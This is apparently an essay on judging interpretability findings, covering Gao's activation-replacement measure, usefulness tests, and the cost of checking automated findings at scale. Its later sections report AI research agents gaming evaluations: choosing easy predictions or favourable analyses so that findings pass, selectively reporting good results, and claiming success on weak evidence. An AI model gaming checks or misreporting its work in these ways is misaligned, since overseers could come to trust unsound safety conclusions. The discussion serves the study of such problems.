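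Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that the field can measure understanding without practical tasks. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger, which shows what a program is doing as it runs. Without one, programmers insert messages into the code and guess from a few clues, which can leave them with unnoticed wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ from today's, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning.

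One of Gao's proposed measures tests labels by putting them to work inside the model. A program predicts a feature's activity from its label, and researchers run the model with the predicted activity in place of the real activity. If $L$ is the model's error at predicting text, the damage is

$$D = L(\text{predicted activity}) - L(\text{real activity})$$

A perfect label would do no damage under this measure, which counts a wrong guess only if it affects what the model does. An ordinary explanation score counts every wrong guess equally. Unlike a usefulness test, this measure doesn't need a practical task or a rival method.

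Gao admits that none of these measures is fully reliable. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest ones, so researchers have to use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, Gao points to the circuit that completes a sentence with the right name. The 2022 account of it involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models to be simple, so this doesn't show that anyone can explain an existing model as simply.

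One commenter doubts that a person can fully understand an AI system, because it contains more detail than anyone can hold in mind. The commenter sees little difference between the more modest goal of answering particular questions more reliably and Google DeepMind's approach. The commenter still wants the work to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to future systems.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that measuring practical results tends to displace understanding. Researchers who study a model's internals need more resources than those who only write prompts, yet both compete on the same score. Projects survive if they raise the score, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works, and eventually people stop asking about understanding separately.

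The post's example is natural language autoencoders. Their descriptions can include invented content, and nobody can trace a sentence back to a particular part of the activation. The author concludes that the method doesn't provide understanding and might also fail as a safety tool. The first conclusion is fair, but the second looks too pessimistic, because the method helped agents without access to training data find a hidden objective.

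Google DeepMind says that a task can itself measure understanding, as the search for a hidden objective does. It also advises researchers to check regularly whether a task still tracks their real goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing rigor and utility*, supports the overall approach but points out that Google DeepMind never fully explains how to tell when a task no longer tracks that goal. One warning sign would be that improvements on the task stop carrying over to a second task built differently, but such a task is often hard to find.

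### Two invented findings

Two hypothetical findings show what these positions imply. Suppose an agent reports that a feature is active when a text quotes someone who is quoting someone else. The report is correct, even for new texts and other languages, but nobody has a use for it.

The agent also reports a direction that it labels "honesty". Adding this direction makes a model admit mistakes in its code more often than the best prompt does. But the direction represents apologising, not honesty, and the model also apologises for mistakes it hasn't made.

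None of the researchers has judged these cases, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from their stated views:

| Position | Nested quotations: true but not useful | "Honesty": useful but wrongly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | True if a good prediction succeeds, but not worth pursuing without a link to a larger goal | A useful method with an unproved label |
| Lindsey | A lead to explore if it seems interesting | A useful result that needs more investigation |
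| Bau | Knowledge worth having | An effect that still needs an explanation |
| Gao | Part of an explanation, if replacing the real activity does little damage | Not an explanation |
| Orgad and colleagues | Exploratory work that others may build on | Useful, but with side effects that count against it |

The lower standard of a correct prediction can expose a wrong label only if the prediction is more likely to succeed under one label than another. Suppose the prediction is that the model will admit more of its real mistakes. If this is 90% likely whether the direction represents honesty or apologising, success isn't evidence for either label. A better prediction is that the model won't admit to mistakes in correct code. If this is 90% likely under "honesty" and 10% likely under "apology", a failure lowers the chance that "honesty" is right from 50% to 10%. An agent that wants its finding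 to pass would do better to choose the first prediction, since it will probably succeed even if the label is wrong.

The wrong label is harmless as long as people use the direction only to get more admissions. It becomes dangerous if someone trusts the label and uses the direction for something else, such as building a lie detector, which would then respond to apologies.

Researchers should decide separately whether to accept the effect and the label. They could record that the direction increases admissions but that its label is unproved. They could also record that the nested-quotation feature is correctly labelled, without studying it further. A single verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" would lose this information.

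In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of standards in general. They want the field to develop shared checks, such as running a method on a random model, but to treat the results as only one aspect of a study's quality, because passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They also describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right. A usefulness test would probably not have settled that dispute, since either account might have helped with a practical task.

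### When an AI system produces thousands of findings

All these positions assume that someone has time to consider each finding. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan says that agents can already run interpretability experiments, and that the bottleneck in 2025 was reviewing and trusting them.

Testing every finding for usefulness would make this bottleneck much worse. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated price, labelling 10,000 features costs about $2. Suppose one run of an auditing agent costs $1 (an invented figure) and each finding needs 200 runs. Even though the findings can share one set of baseline runs, testing all 10,000 would cost about $2 million.

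Testing a random sample of 100 findings cuts the cost to about $20,000. If 60 of them pass, the pass rate for the whole collection is probably between 50% and 70%. But we still wouldn't know which of the other 9,900 would pass, and a sample will usually miss a rare finding that matters more than all the others.

Testing the method as a whole is cheaper still. Researchers can give an agent all 10,000 labels to search, then compare its success with that of runs with no labels and runs with shuffled labels. With 200 runs of each kind, this costs $600. AuditBench tested SAE features in much the same way, as a tool rather than one at a time. A pass shows that the full set of labels helps this agent with this task, but only a small minority of the labels may be useful. A requirement that methods pass such a test would also be hard to meet at present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November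 2026 survey, concludes that tools such as activation oracles don't yet give interpretability agents clear gains.

*Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it, and says that most real evaluation combines the two. For interpretability findings, a reasonable mixture would be to test the method on models with known behaviours, estimate its error rate from a sample of findings, and individually test any finding that someone plans to act on. If an auditor's report depends on three features out of 10,000, testing those three is feasible.

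Individual tests matter most when a decision depends on many findings. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a safety assessment depends on 20 findings being true, and each has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are true is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

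Agents could also try many tasks until their findings pass one by luck. If a useless finding has a 5% chance of passing any one task, its chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tasks is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Requiring stronger evidence when an agent tries more tasks would correct for luck if the agent reports every attempt, but it wouldn't stop the agent from choosing tasks with weak baselines.

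Current evidence on whether agents do this is mixed. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave two automated research systems 20 benchmarks and had them choose four. The systems tended to choose benchmarks with high published scores or the first few on the list, and didn't favour ones that suited their own methods. But when deciding which experiments to report, both systems favoured those with good results on the test data, even if the training or validation results were weak.

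In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to pick the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The share of estimates that clearly supported it rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, and both changes could be due to chance. The agents' verdicts changed more than their estimates did. In 5 of 20 runs, up from 1 of 20, one agent counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two results was significant. An agent could likewise run several tasks as a usefulness test and decide afterwards that passing any one of them is enough.

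Reviewers can catch more of these problems if they see how the agent worked. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for flaws in automated research. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when given only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. In interpretability, *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports that research agents often claim success on weak evidence, and that automated checks that rerun the code find problems human reviewers overlook.

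Agents can also overfit to a score they see too often. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could get a score from a server for each research idea they developed. This setup efficiently finds ideas that do well on one measure, so the winners need another test. In an August 2026 study of agents that train models to behave better, Anthropic tested the best method with a separate behavioural audit and on a model 4.5 times larger, and it still worked in both cases.

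Scientists usually prevent this kind of selection by publishing their plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this fails when the data come from a language model, because a researcher can run the analysis privately before registering it. It proposes registering a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. A developer could similarly commit to an interpretability method, a task and its baselines in advance, then run the comparison once on the next model. This wouldn't work for the label of a single feature, because the feature belongs to one model.

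Somebody has to choose a task with a measurable result before usefulness can be tested. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that simple forms of automated interpretability may work only for safety problems with well-specified objectives. A strict usefulness requirement would push agents further towards those problems and towards findings that are easy to score.
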